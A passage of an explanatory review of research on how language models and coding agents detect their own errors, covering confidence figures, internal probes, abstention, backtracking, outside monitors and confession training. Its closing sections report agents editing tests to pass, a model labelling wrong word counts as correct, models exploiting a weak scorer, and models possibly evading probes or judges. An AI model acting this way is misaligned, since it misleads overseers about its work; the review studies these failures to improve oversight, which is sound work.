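Large drops in Llama's confidence were twice as common at wrong steps as at matched correct ones, so its confidence contains a little information about errors. But if one step in ten were a first error, only about 19% of these drops would occur at an error, and more than nine in ten errors would occur without a large drop. Theron also tested whether confidence rebounds unusually fast after a drop at an error, which would hide the mistake again, but found no sign of this in the 117 drops available.

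Mistakes by the judge, Claude, are unlikely to explain these results. Claude found the exact step containing the error in 85 of 100 faulty solutions from an existing benchmark and agreed with Theron's own reading in 28 of 30 cases. Average path confidence stayed at 94.8% or higher when the marked error was moved one step earlier or later. The study has more serious limits: it covers only small models and mathematics, has one author, and includes only 25 problems for Phi-4. The confidence figures, like Gemma 4's frequent 100s, also vary too little to show what the networks represent.

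### Inserting doubt at the error

Theron next tested whether the models would respond to doubt they had not expressed themselves. The experiment cut each solution off right after the text of the first wrong step, set both confidence figures to either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. In half of the runs, the prompt also told the model to re-examine earlier steps if path confidence was below 50%. For comparison, Theron did the same after correct steps. The table shows how often the models then reached the right answer.

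| Model and prompt | Wrong step, 95% tag | Wrong step, 10% tag | Correct step, 95% tag | Correct step, 10% tag | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 35.8% |
| Llama | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% | 56.0% |
| Mistral | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% | 67.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% | 44.6% |
| Qwen, told to re-examine | 23.0% | 38.0% | 89.8% | 84.0% | 27.7% |
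| Llama, told to re-examine | 16.6% | 32.5% | 76.2% | 53.4% | 58.9% |
| Mistral, told to re-examine | 6.9% | 9.4% | 69.3% | 58.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4, told to re-examine | 3.5% | 38.5% | 90.3% | 81.2% | 20.5% |

Without the instruction, the 10% tag raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 points compared with the 95% tag. When the 10% tag followed a correct step, it lowered the share of right answers, by as much as 22.8 points for Llama with the instruction.

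A developer could use an outside monitor to decide where to insert the low tag. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are really wrong. If the tag gains G points at a wrong step and loses L points at a correct one, it pays off when precision exceeds

π* = L / (G + L)

For Llama without the instruction, G is 10.2 and L is 13.0, so more than 56% of the monitor's flags must be right. Flags based on drops in Llama's own confidence would be right only 19% of the time, which is far too low. Phi-4's threshold of 20.5% is uncertain because the loss was measured on 18 correct partial solutions and was not statistically significant.

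The real thresholds may be higher than those in the table, because the alternative to intervening is to keep the model's own figure, not to use a 95% tag. With its own figures, Llama corrected 13.4% of the errors, which reduces the gain to 7.4 points. If the loss on correct steps stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 64%. False alarms also add up over a solution. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps has a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm before an error at step six.

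Long tasks are difficult for outside monitors too. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) proposes a method for locating the decisive error in an agent's record. It reports that existing methods found this error in 35% to 50% of short records but in fewer than 15% of long ones, while the new method found it in more than 20% of long records.

Theron concludes that error detection, rather than the ability to repair, limits self-correction. The experiment shows that the models can use an expression of doubt once it appears in the text, but their ability to repair errors is also limited. Even when Theron inserted a sentence saying that the step contained an error, the models reached the right answer only 13% to 43% of the time.

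The models also do not seem to detect the error when the low tag prompts them to look for one. With the instruction and the 10% tag, Llama wrote words such as "wait" or "mistake" in 92.3% of continuations after wrong steps and 91.7% after correct ones. For Phi-4, both figures were 83.5%. These words show only that a model began to reconsider, and it may then have kept a correct step, but whether it began to reconsider depended almost entirely on the tag.

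### Coding agents' estimates of their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models' estimates of their success on longer tasks. It used 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. While one agent worked on each task, a second agent built on the same model as the first estimated the probability of success. It did so before the work began, at three points during it, and after the first agent had produced its code. The second agent could read the files but not run any tests. Each cell in the table gives the average estimate, followed by the AUROC for telling successes from failures.

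| When the agent estimated success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| After 25% of the steps | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| After 50% | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| After 75% | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After the work | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |
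| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

During the work, the estimated chance of success fell for successful and failed attempts alike, so the growing doubt was almost useless as a warning. Claude's average estimate dropped to 17% near the end, then returned to 61% for the finished code. The tasks' success rate had not changed, so the change in estimates must have come from what the agent saw and how the question was worded. The prompt during the work included a question about signs of confusion, while the later one contained a finished patch that often looked plausible.

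In all three models, estimates made before starting a task separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary estimates made afterwards, but with 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Claude's 0.64, for instance, has a confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.78. The instruction to look for bugs lowered GPT's estimates about equally for good code (by 0.11) and bad code (by 0.12), which a simple recalibration could also do. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more for bad code than for good code, but these differences were not significant either.

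A separate agent made these estimates, so the study tests whether a model can review work by another copy of itself. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) instead collected estimates from the model doing the task. Five OpenAI and five Claude models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

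All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus's estimates fell. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail. Their AUROC therefore rose at first, then fell below its starting value as confidence on the tasks they would fail caught up. Most of the OpenAI models became better at separating successes from failures. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at this after the task than at the first step, and the models that reasoned before acting were no better than the others.

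These studies measure confidence in final success, so they do not show whether an agent noticed a particular mistake. An agent might notice that it edited the wrong file and still rightly expect to succeed because it can undo the change. Developers have also released stronger models since, and Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models were better at predicting success on short coding tasks.

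### Backtracking and recovery

Reasoning models often abandon one approach and try another, which researchers call backtracking. Kumaran and colleagues argue that signals inside the network, not the written words, must drive these decisions. Every token does come from the network's activations, but those activations can reflect doubts already in the text or ordinary token probabilities. Backtracking alone is therefore not evidence of a separate error signal.

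Training seems to affect whether a model starts to check its work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) examines a "blind spot", in which models fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. In Phi-4, which does not reason at length, adding the word "Wait" after an error raised average accuracy from 0.325 to 0.701, compared with 0.707 for its reasoning version. Theron's sentence about an error, which also began with "Wait", raised Phi-4's corrections from 3% to 43%. Phi-4 could therefore repair many errors that it did not repair unprompted. In both experiments, though, the researchers knew where the error was, so the model did not have to detect it.

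*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) studied naturally occurring errors on visual and mathematical puzzles. On tasks that reward step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as ordinary models, though they still recovered only 23% of the time on one set, VisualPuzzles. Among attempts with a failure, those that contained self-correction recovered 39 percentage points more often. This does not prove that self-correction caused the recovery, since models may correct themselves more readily on problems they can solve.

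A model can also backtrack without writing out its reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked the leading answer of a model that reasons through repeated internal steps. In 32% of cases, the model kept one answer for at least three steps and then switched permanently to another. Of these switches, 52% ended at the right answer, so a switch is not a reliable sign that the new answer is right.

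Some checks are easier because the task specifies what a correct result looks like. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) studied a model that combines given numbers to reach a target. The target is in the prompt, so attention can compare each result with it. The study found components that take part in this check and similar components in the same model before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning did not create the ability from nothing.

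Duan and colleagues collected 1,403 errors from agents that browsed websites or used office software. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help. On desktop and browser tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66% and Kimi K2.5 from 61%. An agent using GPT-5 on a different set of web tasks recovered from 33%.

In 553 of the 725 recoveries, the agent visibly recognised the error. In the other 172, it resolved the problem by carrying on, for example by finally choosing a product after switching back and forth between two pages, so recovery does not always involve detection. Where the agent did recognise an error, a screenshot or an error message may have revealed it. Detecting errors from such feedback is useful in practice, but it does not show that the agent can detect them without it, and it does not help with a mistake that leaves no trace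 on the screen.

### Why stated confidence stays high

Theron's near-zero result contrasts with the experiments on finished answers, in which Gemma rejected a much larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Gemma is larger than Theron's models, but size cannot fully explain the difference. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern as Gemma on finished answers, yet in Theron's experiment a Qwen model of the same generation and size noticeably lowered its confidence at only 1.6% of its errors. The difference must come at least partly from the task, when the model was asked, or how it had to respond.

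Theron suggests that writing a step may commit a model to it. If so, the model would judge the same step better in a new prompt without the earlier confidence figures, but Theron did not test this. Barkan and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. Several Sonnet models in their study separated successes from failures much better when they reflected on their submitted work. But the prompt had also changed to ask for reflection, so the timing may not fully explain the improvement.

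A simpler possibility is that the model copies its earlier figures. By the fifth step, the text contains four pairs of almost identical confidence figures, and another such pair is the easiest continuation. A new prompt without the old figures would remove both the commitment and the pattern to copy, so experimenters would also have to delete the figures while the model is still working on the solution to separate the two explanations.

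The model might also register the error internally without stating it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su et al., 2026) trained a probe on activations from the end of written solutions to math problems. On 200 new problems, the probe predicted which of Qwen2.5-3B's solutions were wrong with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.674 for verbal confidence, 0.676 for the log-probability of the text, and 0.823 for agreement among five samples. On a smaller set, a probe on the first step alone reached 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a simple classifier using that step's text.

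Much of this signal probably reflects how hard the problem is. When Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the probe still gave wrong solutions higher error scores, but the differences in four models correspond to AUROCs of only about 0.54 to 0.69 if the scores are normally distributed. Each figure comes from only 13 to 24 problems. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is about 0.67, which is higher than the 0.537 for path confidence in Theron's study, though Yuan's figure is for whole solutions and Theron's is for single steps. A weak signal about the particular solution may therefore exist without showing up in the model's stated confidence, but these data do not show that the signal is present when the error occurs.

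In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) controlled where the error occurred by replacing one earlier result in a chain of arithmetic steps with a wrong value. They tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A probe distinguished altered from unaltered chains with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. Verbal confidence took only two values, and the error rate was about the same for both.

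The probe might partly detect odd-looking numbers rather than errors in reasoning. Most of its accuracy was already present after the first layer, which seems too early for the network to have checked the arithmetic. However, it still worked on error types missing from its training data. The experimenters also supplied the wrong values, so the result may not apply to mistakes a model makes itself.

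The same probe could not predict whether an altered step would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). This fits the distinction between being on a wrong path and failing in the end, but the test was small. The reported percentages imply 86 problems per condition, and the models solved only 23% to 31% of them without an altered step, so the error could have caused failure in at most about 27 problems.

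Even a real internal error signal may not help a model correct itself. When Yuan and colleagues asked models to retry their solutions, accuracy fell by three points, and it rose by just one point when the models retried only the wrong solutions. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction gained at most four points. Replacing them with activations from correct solutions made the results worse or left them unchanged, but replacement can disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to the error signal, so this result is weak support for their conclusion that the signal plays no causal role.

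Other studies have used internal signals more successfully. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) asked models to reconsider a step whenever an internal confidence score fell below 0.5, and reports an overall improvement that varied between settings. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a probe on intermediate answers to decide when a model should stop reasoning, which cut the number of tokens by 24% without reducing accuracy. Stopping is easier than repairing an error because it only requires recognising that the current answer is right, not finding a better one.

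## How an agent could act on signals of its own errors

### Monitoring and control

A model can detect an error and still do nothing useful about it. Psychologists distinguish monitoring, which is judging one's own performance, from control, which is changing one's behaviour in response. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* applies this distinction to language models and finds that the link between the two is weak. Models often fail to adapt even when they have information that predicts their success. Theron's models, by contrast, responded to doubt that the experimenter inserted but expressed almost none of their own.

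A program around the agent can read a signal of error and decide when to halt the agent, so control does not have to come from the model. The survey describes several such designs. Sun and colleagues use a fast monitor to compare a search agent's reasoning with external evidence. When the reasoning and evidence disagree, a slower monitor uses stored records to suggest a correction. Li and colleagues trained a probe that improved decisions about when to use a tool, although something outside the model had to act on the probe's output. Yang and colleagues use a policy that decides when an agent should ask a human expert for help.

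### Four tests of whether confidence drives behaviour

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models act on their confidence without special training. They used 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each, and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The experiment had four phases:

1. The model chose an option and could not abstain. The researchers recorded its calibrated log-probability and, in a separate prompt, its verbal confidence.
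2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's activations while it decided whether to answer 500 of the questions.
4. The prompt told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its log-probability confidence from the first phase predicted these decisions much better than the difficulty of the question, its wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. With C for confidence, the fitted rule is roughly

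P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(T − C)/τ))

where T, the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, is 77%, and τ, which sets how gradual the change is, is 20 percentage points. At 57% confidence the model abstains 73% of the time, and at 97% it still abstains 27% of the time. This is a loose rule, and confidence on its own reduced the log loss in predicting abstention by only 11%.

Abstaining also did little for accuracy. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them, and 69.1% of those it chose to answer. A program that answered the same number of questions, choosing those with the highest log-probability, would have got about 82% right. That estimate assumes normal distributions and uses the AUROC of 0.74 from Kumaran's study of commitment. The 0.90 that Kumaran and colleagues report here would give about 94%. With either figure, a developer would do better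 to apply a log-probability threshold outside the model than to let GPT-4o decide when to abstain.

The steering experiment provides the causal evidence. The researchers contrasted 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with 25 on which the preference was weak, all answered correctly. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the rate rose to 66.5% when they steered towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% when they steered towards high confidence. Accuracy on the answered questions was 59.2% under low-confidence steering and 53.7% under high-confidence steering, which implies that about 51% of the additional answers were right. The questions that Gemma declined to answer under low-confidence steering were therefore not much harder for it than those it answered.

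This shows that the activation influences the decision, but not that it represents the chance of being right. The researchers built the steering direction from Gemma's preference for answering over abstaining, so it may represent willingness to answer instead. Using mediation analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measure that shift partly by the probability of the abstention option, which is nearly the same thing as the decision it is supposed to explain.

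In the fourth phase, the models abstained more at higher thresholds but did not apply the thresholds as instructed. For GPT-4o, the fitted threshold at which it abstained half the time was about 1.80 · C − 97.6, where C is the model's confidence and both values are in percent. At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so the model often abstained when the instruction allowed it to answer. The fit also implies that if GPT-4o were told to answer only above 97%, it would still answer 16% of the time at 80% confidence and abstain 62% of the time at 100%. Gemma hardly abstained with the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

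Verbal confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for log-probability, although it was worse than log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues infer that models can detect errors using information beyond the output distribution, and suggest that developers could use it for self-monitoring in autonomous systems. But the paper shows only that the extra information predicted abstention, not that it predicted errors. A probe on Gemma's activation just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated log-probability. Because that activation precedes the answer, it cannot contain an evaluation of the finished answer, and a useful signal could still appear afterwards.

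### When to act and when to ask

The right threshold depends on what is at stake. Suppose that a successful action gains 1, an error costs 100 and asking a person costs 2. If p is the probability that the action is right, acting is better than asking when

p · 1 − (1 − p) · 100 > −2

which gives p > 98/101, or about 0.970. For a gain G, an error cost E and an asking cost A, the threshold is (E − A)/(G + E). If an error costs only 5, because the agent can easily undo it, the threshold falls to 0.50.

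The calculation assumes that the agent must either act or ask, and that asking brings no gain. If the person always completes the task correctly when asked, asking is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and the threshold for acting rises to 0.980. If the agent can drop the task without penalty, it should never ask, and the threshold for acting is 100/101, or 0.990.

The rule also needs a calibrated probability, not just a good ranking of answers. If an agent reports 97% confidence but is right 90% of the time, acting is worth 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 on average, compared with −2 for asking.

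A yes-or-no verdict on its own answer can help an agent that already knows how often it succeeds at that type of task. On trivia, Gemma said "yes" to 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a "yes" multiplies the odds of being right by 0.98/0.68, or 1.44, and a "no" multiplies them by 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06. If an agent is right 90% of the time, a "yes" raises its chance of being right to only 93%, so it should ask for help after either verdict. If it is right 99% of the time, a "no" lowers that chance to 86%, so it can ask only after a "no". A weak detector is therefore most useful on tasks the agent seldom gets wrong.

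### What each use requires

| Use | Signal needed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A probe that predicts whether a new answer will be right | Researchers have tested the prediction but only proposed the policy |
| Abstain | Log-probability, verbal confidence or a probe, with a threshold | Tested on single questions |
| Look up information | The probability of a "yes" verdict | Tested on trivia |
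| Ask for help | A calibrated probability of success | Partly tested, mostly with simulated help |
| Backtrack | A signal about the latest step or the path so far | Tested with inserted doubt and with internal scores |
| Stop before an irreversible action | A calibrated probability that this action is right, available before it runs | Proposed; abstention is the closest test |

Kumaran and colleagues propose that a model should retry only when its post-answer activation predicts a successful correction. Retrying after every "no" verdict would already help Gemma somewhat, correcting about 25 errors per 1,000 trivia questions while changing at most 15 right answers to wrong ones. Skipping the retries that are likely to fail would save computation but not improve accuracy, since one wrong answer is usually no worse than another. The prediction is more useful if the agent can ask for help instead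 of retrying. But even in the half of corrections that the probe ranked higher, only about 41% succeeded, so when an error would do serious harm, the agent should ask for help whatever the probe predicts.

For looking up information, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested a complete policy. Their model, Qwen3-4B, answers a trivia question and then scores its answer with a version of P(True) that counts only the two possible verdicts,

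c = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

and the system retrieves documents if c is below a threshold. It then keeps whichever of the two answers has the higher score. Retrieving documents for 25% of the questions raised accuracy by 9.1 points, while retrieving them for every question raised it by 17.8. After additional supervised training, the model gained 18.8 of a possible 19.8 points with retrieval on 58% of the questions. Xie and colleagues suggest using the same score to call a larger model, run a program's code or ask the user, but they did not test these uses.

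The fourth phase of the abstention experiment comes close to testing whether a model will ask for help, because its prompt described the fifth option as seeking advice from an all-knowing model. Ackerman's Delegate Game tested a similar choice with a simulated teammate. Neither experiment shows how an agent would behave if each request for help took up a real person's time.

To backtrack, an agent needs a signal while it is still working. Some studies used such a signal to ask models to reconsider a step when an internal score was low, or to stop their reasoning once a probe classified the answer as correct. The survey also describes a method by Xiang and colleagues that monitors signs of reflection and shortens reasoning by almost 35% with little loss of accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether reasoning models already use their own internal confidence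 to decide when to backtrack.

An agent can't retry or backtrack after an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file, so it has to check for errors beforehand. A missed error matters more here than a false alarm. Gemma's verdict would be a poor check on its own, because it marked about two thirds of the model's wrong answers as correct. A developer could instead make the agent ask for approval before every irreversible action and rely on confidence only for other actions.

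### What a weak detector is worth over 100 steps

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of an error, and any unrepaired error spoils the result. It finishes without an error 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it detects and repairs 32% of its errors, the share of its own wrong trivia answers that Gemma rejected, the rate of unrepaired errors falls to 0.68% per step, and the agent finishes with none 51% of the time.

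This assumes that errors are independent, that the detection rate for trivia answers carries over to an agent's steps, that every repair succeeds and that false alarms do no harm. The next table relaxes the last two assumptions. It uses Gemma's false-alarm rate, which is 2% of correct answers, so the agent also stops at about two correct steps per run.

| Repairs and false alarms | Remaining errors per step | Runs without an error |
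|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1.00% | 37% |
| All detected errors repaired, false alarms harmless | 0.68% | 51% |
| A third of detected errors repaired, false alarms harmless | 0.89% | 41% |
| All detected errors repaired, one false alarm in ten spoils a correct step | 0.88% | 41% |
| A third repaired, one false alarm in ten spoils a correct step | 1.09% | 33% |

If the agent fixes every error the detector catches, the detector does more harm than good once 16% of its false alarms lead the agent to spoil a correct step. If the agent fixes only a third of them, as Gemma did in its second attempts at trivia questions, the threshold is about 5%.

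Asking a person avoids spoiled steps but takes up the person's time. If a spoiled run costs 100, each question costs 2 and the person fixes every error the detector flags, then at Gemma's rates the agent would ask 2.3 questions per run, which would cost 4.6 and save about 14. If the agent instead asked after every sharp drop in its stated confidence, it would ask about four questions per run, which would cost 8.3 and save only 3.4. This second estimate uses the rates Theron found for Llama, whose confidence dropped sharply at 8.7% of wrong steps and 4.1% of correct ones.

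### Confident errors and lenient judgements

An average detection rate can hide a detector's failure to catch the errors that matter most. Suppose half of an agent's errors are hesitant and half are confident, and its detector catches 60% of the hesitant ones and 4% of the confident ones, for an average of 32%. If the agent already asks for help whenever it is hesitant, the detector adds almost nothing. A signal that tracks commitment more than correctness, as verbal confidence appeared to do in Kumaran's multiple-choice experiments, is likely to fail in this way. The survey cites work by Simhi and colleagues that found false statements made with high certainty across many models and tasks.

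An agent may also judge its own work too leniently, although the comparison of Gemma's own errors with supplied wrong answers could not establish this. The survey reports that Prasad and Nguyen put models in debates that only one side could win. The models became more certain as the debate went on, and opponents stated confidence levels that could not both be right. A debate is closer than that comparison to an agent defending a course of action, but a debate prompt also encourages a model to argue for its side.

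In the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues, the second copy of GPT-5.2-Codex greatly overestimated the success of finished patches. This copy had not written the code, so a bias toward its own earlier work cannot explain the error. It may have misunderstood the task in the same way as the first copy, or judged the patches plausible because it would have written similar ones.

If an agent always reports a probability of being correct that is 20 points too high, a developer can compensate by raising the threshold for acting without asking by 20 points. This does not work if the agent is lenient only about certain errors, because a higher threshold then makes it ask about many correct actions before it starts to catch those errors.

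### How training changes the signal

Most deployed models go through reinforcement learning, in which training makes outputs that earn a high reward more probable. Xie and colleagues argue that this damages confidence. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, minimises

−Σ log p(tₜ | x, t₁, …, tₜ₋₁)

over the tokens of those answers. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning has no such target. If one answer earns slightly more than another, repeated updates can push its probability towards 1, even though the evidence for it is only slightly better.

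To test the argument, they trained Qwen3-4B further on seven tasks in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), and DPO (which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers). The table gives averages over the tasks.

| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC for correctness | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
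| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The paper's abstract states that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but GRPO left the AUROC almost unchanged and lowered the calibration error. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot show how much that earlier training harmed the reliability of its confidence. The DPO results support the abstract's claim more clearly. On school mathematics problems, DPO raised accuracy from 92.5% to 93.8% but lowered the AUROC from 0.773 to 0.629. The improvement from supervised fine-tuning may not extend to unfamiliar tasks, because the training data covered the same seven tasks and included examples of self-evaluation.

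The retrieval experiment gives stronger evidence of excessive confidence. Before further training, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered retrieval only from 25% to 31%, so nearly all of the model's confidence scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9. About 69% were at or above 0.9, yet only 54% of its answers were right. Even if every right answer was in the high-confidence group, at least 22% of that group was wrong. An agent that applied the threshold of 0.97 to these scores would be relying on inaccurate estimates of the chance that an answer is right.

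Developers might respond by rewarding good confidence reports directly. If a model gets more reward whenever a monitor approves its work, its best strategy is always to report 100% confidence. A better reward is the negative squared error, −(c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a fixed chance p of being right then gets the highest average reward by stating c = p. Rewarding the signal doesn't always corrupt it. According to the survey, Liu and colleagues made models' stated uncertainty match their internal uncertainty more closely by using a measure of self-assessment as an additional signal in reinforcement learning.

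But rewarding calibration can make a model's answers worse. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the model loses three times the squared error of its stated confidence. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3 − 3 · 0.21 = −0.33 if it tries to answer correctly and states 30% confidence. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence, it gets 0. Developers can prevent this by rewarding the confidence report separately, so that its score does not affect how the answer is trained.

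Training may also make internal probes unreliable. If developers train a model until a probe stops flagging errors, the model may make fewer errors, or its activations may change so that the probe no longer detects its errors. The survey reports experiments in which models could control some of their own activation patterns when prompted, so a model may be able to influence probe readings. A developer who wants to keep a probe as a check should avoid using its output as a reward and should retest it after each round of training.

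### Self-monitors and independent monitors

A second monitor helps to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose the 100-step agent catches 32% of its own errors and an outside model catches 40%. If the two detect errors independently, together they catch 59%, and if every caught error is repaired, 66% of runs end with no errors left. If the agent catches only errors that the outside model would also catch, together they still catch 40%, and 55% of runs end with no errors left. Their false alarms also add up unless they occur on the same steps.

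The outside monitor should therefore differ from the agent in its knowledge or evidence. The coding results suggest that a second copy of the same model is a weak choice. A test program, a database record or the fast monitor in Sun's search agent can add evidence the agent did not use. Self-monitoring is more useful as a first check that takes little compute and can trigger these slower ones. For actions with serious consequences, the independent check should run even when the agent reports no doubt, because otherwise the errors it is confident about would go unchecked.

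### Honest mistakes and concealed violations

An agent can also do the wrong thing on purpose. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests instead of fixing the program. It may be 99% confident that the tests will pass, and be right, so an error detector trained to predict success would not flag the edit. To catch such cases, a monitor has to check whether the agent followed its instructions as well as whether the action will work.

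OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report such violations. After the main answer, a system message prompts the model to write a separate report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare the method to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for the original misbehaviour.

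In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes in its reasoning that exact counts are hard and that it should approximate. It then writes the letter and puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count is correct. In the confession, it reports that it did not follow the word-count instruction.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. From OpenAI's definition, this appears to be a share of all responses, so the model must have failed to confess a larger share of its violations. For example, if it broke an instruction in 20% of its responses, it would have failed to confess 22% of the violations.

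Almost all the misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Confessions therefore cannot replace error detection. A model can report a shortcut it has registered, but it cannot report that it wrongly gave Babbage's birthplace as Cambridge if it has not detected the error.

OpenAI also tested whether a flawed reward would make the confessions less accurate. A weaker model scored both the answers and the confessions, and the model in training learned to exploit this scorer. Its answers scored higher while becoming less accurate, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a false one that would convince the scorer.

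That explanation depends on how well the judge can check the report. The judge can compare an admission with the transcript, but it can reject a false claim that nothing went wrong only if it finds the violation itself. A more capable model may learn which violations the judge cannot find, and then a false denial would get as much reward as the truth. A dishonest model could also use its knowledge of itself to misrepresent its abilities during evaluation, according to the survey. OpenAI describes its result as a proof of concept at limited scale.

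Confessions also come after the answer, and OpenAI notes that they reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. For example, an agent that has already sent a payment can only report it. A developer could hold each irreversible action until the agent reports on it, but OpenAI's results concern finished answers and do not show whether reports about planned actions would be as honest. A false report could do the most damage before an irreversible action, so the developer would also need a check that does not rely on the agent's account.
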